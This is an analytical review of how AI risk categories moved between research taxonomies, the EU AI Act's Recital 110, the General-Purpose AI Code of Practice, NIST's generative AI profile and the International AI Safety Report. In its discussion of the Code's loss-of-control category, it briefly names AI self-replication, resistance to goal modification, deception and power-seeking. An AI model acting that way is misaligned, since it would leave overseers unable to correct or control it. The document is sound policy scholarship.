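# AI risk categories in the EU Code of Practice, the NIST generative AI profile and the International AI Safety Report: where they came from and whether they changed obligations

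## Lists of AI risks, reviews that merge them, and the three policy documents

A risk taxonomy is a list that sorts risks into named categories by a stated principle, such as cause or type of harm. Researchers, companies and governments have written dozens of them for artificial intelligence, nearly all since 2020. Some researchers have since merged existing lists into synthesized taxonomies. Over the same years, similar categories have appeared in three documents that governments and AI companies use: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the International AI Safety Report, and NIST AI 600-1, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, for example.

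There are many lists of AI risks because people write them for different purposes. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) reviews a range of earlier lists, which divide the subject in different ways. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted 21 risks of language models by the kind of harm, from hate speech to environmental damage. Critch and Russell sorted society-wide harms by who, if anyone, is accountable for them. Clare's model follows the stages of development, with misalignment (an AI system having the wrong goals) arising in training, misuse in deployment, and systemic risks as AI spreads through society. A list from the RAND Corporation covers only military AI. Arda then proposes another taxonomy, of 12 risks to domestic and international politics. This is reasonable enough, since a list for testing chatbots is of little use to someone worried about an arms race, but it shows how the number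 of lists keeps growing.

Different authors also use the same word for different things. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A developer can reduce leaks by cleaning the training data, but that doesn't stop a government from using the model to surveil its citizens. Anyone who compares two lists by their headings alone will mistake these for the same risk.

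### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, tried to combine the lists in one database. In April 2024 they registered a protocol and searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language documents that proposed a classification of AI risks, excluding those about a single sector or kind of risk. The search, together with references and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records.

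Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each accept-or-reject decision and moves the papers most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. One of their stopping rules was a run of 50 irrelevant records. They screened 7,945 records and did not screen the other 9,343. The program had a bug and placed several thousand places down the list one of four papers that the team already knew to be essential. After the team switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records.

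After reading the full texts, the team kept 43 documents. It added 31 more from recommendations received between May 2024 and December 2025, for a total of 74. The team then copied out each risk category and subcategory, keeping as close to the original wording as possible, and got 1,725 entries. Because the lists overlap heavily, the same danger appears many times among these entries.

The team sorted the entries using "best fit" framework synthesis. In this method, researchers pick a published taxonomy, try to file a sample of entries under it, change the categories where entries don't fit, and repeat until the categories stop changing. The team did this twice because some source lists dealt with how risks arise and others with the harms that result.

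The first product is the Causal Taxonomy, which grew out of a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy. It has three variables:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or "other" caused the risk.
- **Intent:** the outcome was intentional, unintentional, or the source did not specify.
- **Timing:** the risk arises before deployment, after it, or at both or an unspecified time.

Using a language model to write fake news for political gain would count as a human, intentional and post-deployment risk. Across the database, the source documents attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35%. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before. These figures reflect what authors chose to write about and are very weak evidence of where harm comes from.

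The team started its second product, the Domain Taxonomy, with six areas of risk from a 2022 paper on language models by Weidinger and colleagues. Many entries did not fit any of these areas, notably those about the safety of AI systems themselves, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers. The revised version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
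| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
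| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

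The two meanings of privacy now sit apart, with leaks in domain 2 and malicious surveillance in domain 4.

On average, a framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. More than three quarters of the documents dealt with AI system safety in some form, while 7% mentioned multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and 3% mentioned AI welfare. Such lists usually have gaps, so a category's absence from a policy document is by itself weak evidence that anybody decided to leave it out.

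Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a single reviewer coded each entry and that nobody has formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way. They also note that the database has no information on how likely or severe each risk is, or on how risks interact. A regulator can therefore use it to look up the risks other people have worried about, but not to decide which few should be compulsory to address.

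### A taxonomy for the AI Act's "systemic risks"

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) has a narrower scope and was written with the EU's AI Act in mind. (Uuk and Slattery worked on both syntheses.) The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act called for compliance guidance by May 2025, and Uuk and colleagues offered their paper, published on 22 November 2024, as a contribution to that work.

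They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers each screened all the titles and abstracts and settled disagreements by discussion. That left 112 documents for a closer check, after which they kept 86. They then drew up 13 categories of systemic risk, listed alphabetically to avoid ranking them: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

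Fifty sources of risk accompany the categories. A source is a factor that causes or contributes to a harm. For example, the ability to automate jobs is a source, and disruption of the economy is the risk. The sources include energy-intensive computing, the ability to enhance pathogens, biased training data, terrorist access, and the pace of development relative to regulation. Some are properties of a model that a provider could test for, while others, such as geopolitical competition, are well outside any one company's control.

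Uuk and colleagues based this first version of the categories on a rapid review of the 86 documents and said that thorough coding was still under way. Many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and the team took no position on whether any of the risks was plausible. The team also took its definition of systemic risk from the AI Act, drew search terms partly from the Act, and used the Act's examples to organise what it found. The taxonomy would therefore look somewhat like later EU documents even if no official had read it.

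### The three policy documents

The Code of Practice is the only one of the three with a direct tie to binding law. Independent experts wrote it with participation from industry and other interested groups, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls it a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. It is meant for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all such providers. The third chapter, on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission and the AI Board, another EU body, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.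 The Commission's page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline for signing, but providers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

The American document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024). NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and the profile applies its general AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 to AI that generates text, images and other content. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the department to produce the profile. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still lists the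 profile, with a release date of 26 July 2024. The profile is intended for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI, a far larger group than the Code's intended readers. It defines twelve risks and recommends actions for managing them. Following it is voluntary, though other laws may still apply to organisations that ignore it. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had an evidence base in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

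The International AI Safety Report came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also chaired one of the Code's working groups, leads the writing, and an advisory panel includes nominees of about 30 countries. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 under the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews scientific evidence, mainly for policymakers. It recommends no particular policy and creates no duties.

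*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, collected 831 measures against AI risks from 13 documents, including the NIST profile, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the third draft of the EU Code of Practice. Many of the measures came with no indication of which risk they were meant to reduce, so a document can evidently list risks and measures without linking them. The NIST profile was one of the few documents that did propose such links.

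### Article 55 of the AI Act

The duties behind the Code's safety chapter come from Article 55 of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* that a model can fall into this class in two ways. Its capabilities may match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission may also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

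Providers of all general-purpose models already have the baseline duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Open-source models escape some of the paperwork unless they carry systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the legal text, has the four further duties. A provider must:

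- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- assess what systemic risks the model's development, market release or use could create at EU level, and where those risks come from, and then mitigate both the risks and their sources;
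- keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, document them, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The second duty is the broadest, and it names no risks. Nothing in Article 55 mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or elections. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples, but providers have to use the Code for a working list. Under Article 55, providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Those that follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

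The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended much of the AI Act but did not change Article 55. It rewrote the paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, but the Commission must still check whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

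Any claim that one list influenced another depends on which came first, so the table includes the Repository's first public version and the last draft before the final Code, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That draft had 16 commitments specifically for providers of models with systemic risk.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST releases its AI Risk Management Framework |
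| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | Interim edition of the International AI Safety Report |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST releases NIST AI 600-1 |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| August 2024 | First version of the MIT AI Risk Repository |
| 22 November 2024 | Uuk and colleagues publish their taxonomy |
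| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the Code of Practice |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report |
| March 2026 | Version of the Repository with 1,725 risks from 74 documents |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force |
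| 2026 and 2027 | AI Office can enforce the rules, first for new models and then for existing ones |

Article 55 had been law for almost a year when the final Code appeared, and it binds providers whether or not they sign the Code. A category in the Code might therefore add to a company's duties, or it might only name something the company already had to do. It is less clear how a category in the NIST profile or the International AI Safety Report could create a duty at all.

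## How to tell borrowing from resemblance

Three documents may all warn about chemical weapons and cyberattacks because they copied from one another, because they drew on the same older text, or because their writers independently thought of the same fairly obvious dangers. The difference matters for judging whether merging risk lists has affected policy. From here on, "uptake" means that a category entered a later document from an earlier source and that there is evidence of the transfer.

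The evidence can be better or worse. From strongest to weakest, it might be:

1. an explicit citation, where the writers name an earlier document as the source of a category;
2. copied wording, especially long or odd phrases that recur in the same order;
3. a documented drafting link, such as a legal instruction to consult the earlier document;
4. shared authors;
5. similarity and nothing else.

A citation alone does not show borrowing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue from October 2024, is one of the few works to name the MIT AI Risk Repository, and it describes the Repository as the work it most closely resembles. The catalogue was therefore written with knowledge of the Repository, but it mentions the Repository under related work, and comparing a list with someone else's is different from taking a category from it.

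Identical wording can be nearly as strong evidence of borrowing as a citation, particularly if it includes a mistake. Two people writing independently could easily both use "cyberattacks", but they are unlikely to leave out the same comma. A link between the documents' drafters is weaker evidence because it shows only that they had the opportunity, and perhaps a reason, to borrow.

Two patterns look like borrowing between a pair of documents when the real story is different. In one, both documents descend from a common ancestor, so that they agree without either having influenced the other. In the other, which might be called reverse flow, the research review takes its categories from the policy document. Dates help with both, and they are the cheapest test, since no published list can have shaped a document that was already finished. (People do circulate unpublished drafts, so a date rules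 out the published version only.)

### A footnote in the NIST profile

The only explicit citation among the three policy documents is in footnote 5 of the NIST profile. NIST suggests there that organisations could sort its twelve generative AI risks into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks. It describes this scheme as "derived in part from" the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and adds the interim report's corresponding headings in parentheses ("malfunction", "malicious use" and "systemic risks"). The interim report appeared in May 2024, before NIST's editorial board approved the profile on 25 July.

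NIST borrowed only three headings for grouping its risks, though, and none of the risks themselves. It offers the scheme as "one possible way" to group them, leaves the main list in alphabetical order, and puts data privacy under all three headings. Some of the footnote's labels also differ from the main list's, such as "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" where the list has "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". Perhaps NIST's staff already had their risks, under slightly different names, when they read the interim report and added the grouping.

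The origin of the twelve risks is harder to establish. NIST credits President Biden's executive order, public comments, and a public working group on generative AI. The working group concentrated on governance, content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. These are ways to manage risks, so they explain the profile's recommendations much better than its list of risks. NIST's account of its inputs gives no more specific origin for a category such as "Value Chain and Component Integration".

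The NIST profile and the MIT Repository share many topics, including privacy, toxic content, false information, environmental harm and cyberattacks. NIST cannot have taken them from the Repository, because Slattery and colleagues released its first version in August 2024, after NIST had finished.

### Recital 110 and the lists of 2023

The Code of Practice's origins are better documented and begin in the AI Act. The Act defines systemic risk abstractly, so legislators added examples in Recital 110. The recital attributes several of these to unnamed "international approaches", which had "so far identified the need to pay attention to" certain risks. The wording is enough to identify at least two of these approaches and a third text behind them.

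The most recent source for most of the list is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code that the G7 published on 30 October 2023. It lists seven kinds of risk that developers should attend to when they test their systems, and Recital 110 lists the same seven in the same order.

Five of the seven go back another three months, to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) dates the announcement to 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and to give "significant attention" to five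 topics. The G7 and the recital later list these topics in the same order.

| Topic | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | Same as G7 |
| Cyberattacks | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Same phrase; "cyber capabilities" becomes "offensive cyber capabilities" | Same as G7 |
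| Tool use | "the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same as G7 |
| Self-copying | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Same as G7 |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | "give rise to harmful bias and discrimination" | Same as G7 |
| Disinformation and privacy | Absent | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Same as G7 |
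| Chain reactions | Absent | "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Same as G7 |
| Misuse and control | Absent | Absent | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The row on weapons is the strongest evidence of borrowing. The White House text has a comma between "design" and "acquisition". The G7 text and the recital both lack it, which leaves the meaningless phrase "design acquisition". Both also contain the strange expression "an entire domain activity", presumably meant to be "domain of activity". It would be very surprising if the legislators had arrived at either wording by chance, or had worked from the White House text alone.

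The recital leaves out the reminder, found in both earlier documents, that hacking skills are also useful for defence. It also rearranges the sentence on cyberattacks and drops the word "which", so the official text of the law reads "the ways in vulnerability discovery [...] can be enabled". Hurried adaptation of someone else's sentence tends to produce errors like this.

There is also evidence of how the text could have passed from the White House to the G7 and then to the EU. In the July document, the White House promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. Inflection, which had signed the commitments, wrote when the G7 code came out that it built on commitments "like those made at the White House in July" (Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*). Habuka and Socol de la Osa also describe the code as building on existing policies of G7 members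 (*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). The South China Morning Post reported that the EU had taken part in the G7 talks since they began in May 2023. VentureBeat reported on the day the code appeared that EU negotiators were still finishing the AI Act (*To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*).

Disinformation, critical infrastructure and chain reactions are all missing from the White House list. Because the EU took part in both negotiations, European officials may have proposed them to the G7 and then brought them back to the EU as an international approach. The wording proves that the G7 code and the recital share a text, but it doesn't show which government wrote the new parts.

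The last row of the table has a different source, the Bletchley Declaration, which governments and the EU agreed at the British summit in November 2023, two days after the G7 code. The phrase about unintended issues of control matches a sentence in the declaration. So "international approaches" covers at least these two documents, and the idea of losing control of an AI system came into the recital mostly from the declaration. The closest item in the older lists is the G7's on self-replication.

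### From the recital to the Code

Article 56(1) of the Act calls for codes of practice to take international approaches into account, so the experts who drafted the Code had instructions to look at documents of this kind. In the opening statement of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups cite this article and describe themselves as "principally guided" by the Act. They also mention the literature on AI governance, earlier EU codes such as the one on disinformation, nearly 430 submissions to a consultation, and their own expertise. The Commission's press release, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), also mentions a workshop with providers of general-purpose models.

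The draft's taxonomy names no outside taxonomy as a source, but much of its wording matches the recital's. Its entry on cyberattacks mentions "vulnerability discovery or exploitation". The entry on weapons has "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use", adding a comma that the recital omits after "design". The entry on large-scale manipulation refers to "risks to democratic values and human rights", where the recital has "threats to" both. The entry on discrimination has "individuals, communities, or societies", which differs from the recital only by its second comma.

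The draft's list of risk sources is even closer to recital 110, which says that systemic risks depend on a model's "access to tools, novel or combined modalities, release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails". (Modalities are kinds of input and output, such as text or images.) All four appear in the draft as separate entries, almost word for word. One of the draft's main categories, the use of AI to automate AI research, has no direct counterpart in the recital. The nearest phrase is about models "training other models".

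The final safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4. It presents them as the result of applying the Act's definition while "taking into account international approaches pursuant to Article 56(1) and recital 110". This wording is closer to a legal formula than to a citation, because neither it nor the recital names the approaches. A reader can trace them to the G7 and the White House only by comparing phrases.

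This works quite well for two of the four risks. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks uses the White House list's phrase "lowering the barriers to entry", and its series of activities again includes design, development, acquisition and use. The entry on cyber offence refers to "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use". The phrase "operational use" appears in the 2023 texts and the recital but not in the first draft's entry on cyberattacks, so somebody seems to have gone back to the older wording between the first draft and the last.

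The loss of control category combines elements with different origins. Its phrase misalignment "with human intent" resembles the sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, and self-replication was already on the White House list. Resistance to having one's goals modified, deception and power-seeking come from other sources.

Harmful manipulation is the hardest category to trace. The recital mentions disinformation and threats to democratic values, but the core of the Code's definition, "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", does not appear in the recital, the G7 code or the White House commitments. In the online edition of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say the text came out of several rounds of drafting, with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. A phrase can enter a text that way without any public record of who suggested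 it.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, took part in the drafting. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, it complained that remote and speculative risks were over-represented, "following definitions put forward by some large developers". The claim has some support, since seven large developers had signed the White House list of July 2023 and model providers had their own workshop before the first draft. But the public record doesn't establish whether the companies or the government wrote the White House list, which included bias and discrimination alongside weapons and self-replication. By the time work on the Code began in October 2024, most of the risks were also in the preamble of an EU law, so the drafters didn't need to get those from a company.

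Shared phrases can show where the words came from, but not why the drafters kept a risk or whether they would have chosen it anyway. Biological weapons would probably be in the Code even if the White House had never published anything. Both the idea and its usual wording were in official documents in 2023, before either synthesized taxonomy existed, so neither taxonomy could have introduced them to policymakers.

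### Did the synthesized taxonomies reach the Code?

Uuk and colleagues meant their taxonomy to help with the Code, but the press release for the first draft is dated 14 November 2024 and their paper 22 November, so the published paper cannot have shaped the first draft's list. They had begun testing search terms in May, so the drafters might have seen unpublished versions, but the draft's taxonomy section contains no sign of this.

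The final Code, however, includes a few things that are in the paper but not in the first draft. An appendix lists examples of risks that companies should draw on when they look for systemic risks beyond the specified four, including "non-human welfare" and "concentration of power". Neither was among the corresponding examples in the first draft, from November 2024. Uuk and colleagues have a category called "Harms to non-humans", which covers animals and AI capable of suffering, and another called "Power", which covers the concentration of military, economic or political power.

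The final Code also lists characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic, including "Difficult or impossible to reverse". The first draft's list had no such entry. Uuk and colleagues use the same five words when they describe their category "Irreversible change" as change that "may be difficult or impossible to reverse".

This is the best evidence that the Code borrowed from a synthesized taxonomy, but it isn't very strong. "Difficult or impossible to reverse" is an ordinary English expression, unlike "design acquisition", and concentrated power is a common worry. Non-human welfare appears less often in lists of AI risks, so it is the most suggestive of the three, but hundreds of people took part in the drafting and any of them could have asked for it. The taxonomy came first and the topics match, but there is no citation or record of a submission to confirm the borrowing. Even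 if the Code did borrow these items, the effect would be limited, because all three are outside the four risks that the Code specifies by name.

The MIT Repository appeared about three months before the first draft, so the draft could have borrowed from it. The draft's headings "Actor(s) driving the risk" and "Intent", which has the options intentional and unintentional, resemble the entity and intent variables of the Repository's Causal Taxonomy. But the G7 code had already distinguished accidental from intentional risks, and the recital separates intentional misuse from unintended problems of control. The draft's list also has no equivalent of the Repository's third variable, timing.

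Tracing anything to the Repository is generally hard, because Slattery and colleagues copied its entries from other people's lists and nearly every risk in it had already appeared elsewhere. A drafter could have taken a similar entry from the Repository or from one of its sources, and the finished text would look the same. Showing that the Repository itself had an effect would require a citation, a drafter's recollection, or a feature the team invented, such as the exact division into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The Code does not use that division, and its published taxonomy does not mention the Repository.

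The Repository also came too late to supply the main categories of the International AI Safety Report. The interim edition of May 2024 already grouped risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as NIST's footnote confirms. The editions of January 2025 and February 2026 came after the Repository and could have drawn on it for particular risks. A reference to it in either edition would be evidence that the writers knew the work.

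The Code's first draft may have borrowed one term from NIST's profile. It lists "Confabulation" among the dangerous tendencies of models. NIST prefers this word for what most people call hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, and uses it to name one of the profile's twelve risks. The final Code refers instead to a tendency to "hallucinate". A single word that other researchers also use is weak evidence of borrowing, though it fits the chairs' stated intention to consider the work of standard-setting organisations.

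The Code and the NIST profile also overlap on weapons and cyberattacks, but here a common source is the simpler explanation. NIST writes of "lowered barriers" for offensive cyber capabilities and of "automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities". This wording is close to the 2023 White House text, which came from the same administration that ordered the profile. The Code got its version through the G7 and the recital. Its drafters and NIST's staff could have written similar entries without reading each other's work.

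### People who worked on more than one document

The same names recur across the policy documents and the research reviews, most prominently Yoshua Bengio. The table lists the main overlaps.

| Person | International AI Safety Report | Code of Practice | Synthesized taxonomies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair, technical risk mitigation | None |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer, interim and 2025 editions | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | None |
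| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | Chair, governance | None |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writer | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | None |
| Carina Prunkl | Lead writer, 2026 edition | None | Uuk and colleagues |
| Stephen Casper | Writer | None | MIT Repository |
| Peter Slattery | None | None | Both |
| Risto Uuk | None | None | Both |

"None" in the Code's column means the person was not a chair or vice-chair. Hundreds of others contributed to the Code.

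Bengio and Privitera worked on both the International AI Safety Report and the Code, so the two groups very likely knew each other's categories and arguments. For the same reason, similarities between the two documents are weaker evidence of broad agreement.

It doesn't establish that a particular category moved from one document to the other, or in which direction. The inference is weaker still because Bommasani's group dealt with transparency and copyright, where the list of systemic risks hardly comes up. A separate working group on risk identification, chaired by Matthias Samwald with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs, covered the subject closest to that list. Chairs also had to accommodate comments from companies, governments and campaigners, so the Code is not simply a record of what the chairs believed.

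Slattery and Uuk worked on both synthesized taxonomies, which is a reason to treat the taxonomies as related, but neither researcher was a chair or vice-chair of the Code. Prunkl links a synthesis to a policy document more directly, because she co-wrote the November 2024 taxonomy and then led the writing of the International AI Safety Report published in February 2026. She could have carried categories from the taxonomy into the report, but the report's three main groups were in place before that taxonomy came out.

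None of the NIST profile's eight named authors wrote either of the two syntheses or was among the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs. NIST's staff still borrowed from the interim report, presumably by reading it.

### When the review borrows from the policy

In at least one case, researchers clearly took categories from the law. Uuk and colleagues relied on the Act for search terms and examples, and quoted Recital 110 in full. They then found that the academic literature discusses threats to democracy, discrimination, security and weapons, all of which are in the recital.

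The findings may still be right, and the team also reported categories that the recital lacks, such as harms to non-humans. But its taxonomy agrees with the Code partly because both groups started from the same passage of the law. The agreement is therefore not independent support for the Code's list.

The MIT Repository may have a similar problem. Slattery and colleagues kept adding documents until December 2025, long after NIST's profile and the interim report were out. They accepted reports without peer review if they proposed a classification of AI risks, and 15 of the 74 documents are reports. The full list is in a supplementary table, which is worth checking for NIST's profile and the interim report before using the Repository to confirm either of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's separate collection of measures against AI risks did draw on policy documents, including NIST's profile.

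Reverse flow can also distort counts of how often a risk appears. The White House commitments, the G7 code, Recital 110 and the Code of Practice all warn that AI could make it easier to acquire weapons and to discover software vulnerabilities. A reviewer who included all four would record four endorsements of each risk, although much of the text goes back to one list of testing topics from July 2023.

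## Three meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" has three meanings, so counting the documents that mention it would be misleading. In finance, it is the risk that a whole system breaks down because its parts depend on one another. In the AI Act, it is a large-scale risk that comes with the most capable general-purpose models. In the International AI Safety Report, it is harm to society from widespread use of AI. The NIST profile uses the term as another name for its group of "ecosystem / societal risks".

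The financial meaning is the oldest. In a much-cited definition, Kaufman and Scott describe it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, connect this definition to the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. The risk depends on how banks are connected, so an otherwise unremarkable bank can bring down others if enough of them have lent it money.

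The AI Act kept the term "systemic risk" from finance but changed most of its meaning. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that financial systemic risk comes from dependencies inside the financial system, whereas many of the risks from AI models, such as damage to democracy, come from how a model interacts with society. The last item in Recital 110, about an event that leads to a chain reaction, is the part of the Act that most resembles a banking crisis.

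### Article 3(65), condition by condition

The Act's definition of systemic risk builds on two others, which are also in the European Commission's *Article 3*. "Risk" is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk then has to meet three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
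2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

**Specific to high-impact capabilities.** This condition excludes the most, and how much depends on what "specific" means. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

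- The *type* of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if older models gave an attacker a little help and the newest gave much more.
- The risk must come from something the most advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too. Writing text would count, so bias and false statements could qualify.

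Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the comparison of levels is the correct reading. It fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, which says that systemic risks increase with model capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also assume that high-impact capabilities exclude generic abilities such as producing text. Oddly, this reading means that a danger equally high in old and new models is not systemic, however high it is.

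Hacker and colleagues see at best "a narrow road" to treating hallucinations, or false statements by chatbots, as a systemic risk. They cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its more capable successor, GPT-4. Both models are old now, but if better models make fewer errors, the risk is hardly specific to the best ones. However, a more capable model might state its errors more convincingly, so that more people act on them.

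In a statement accompanying the European Commission's final text, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter also call this condition the "core component" of the definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They also asked the Commission to state that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

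Another problem with the condition is that the frontier moves. Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, because it measures the best models against the best models. Hacker and colleagues add that a model can drop out of the class when a stronger one appears, even though people still use the old one in the same ways and it is just as dangerous. The Act's presumption, which covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, probably reduces this problem, because a model's training computation stays the same when stronger models appear. But the presumption becomes too broad over time. The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and most of those will be far from the frontier.

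It is also unclear whether a model must pose a systemic risk to fall into the class. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities appear to be enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also meet the definition in Article 3(65), because otherwise a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky. The Act does let the provider of such a model argue to the Commission that the model's "specific characteristics" should exempt it.

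**Significant impact on the Union market.** Read narrowly, this condition covers only economic effects. The EU adopted the Act under its power to harmonise internal market rules, which may explain the wording. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading in which the market includes the legal rights that govern it, but they admit that the text doesn't settle the matter. They also note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has the same legal basis but no such condition.

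In practice the condition probably excludes little. Hacker and colleagues argue that biased hiring software keeps people out of the jobs that suit them best, and that biased credit scoring cuts people off from loans. Both affect the market even in the narrow sense. Large-scale harm to health or security would very likely affect the European economy too.

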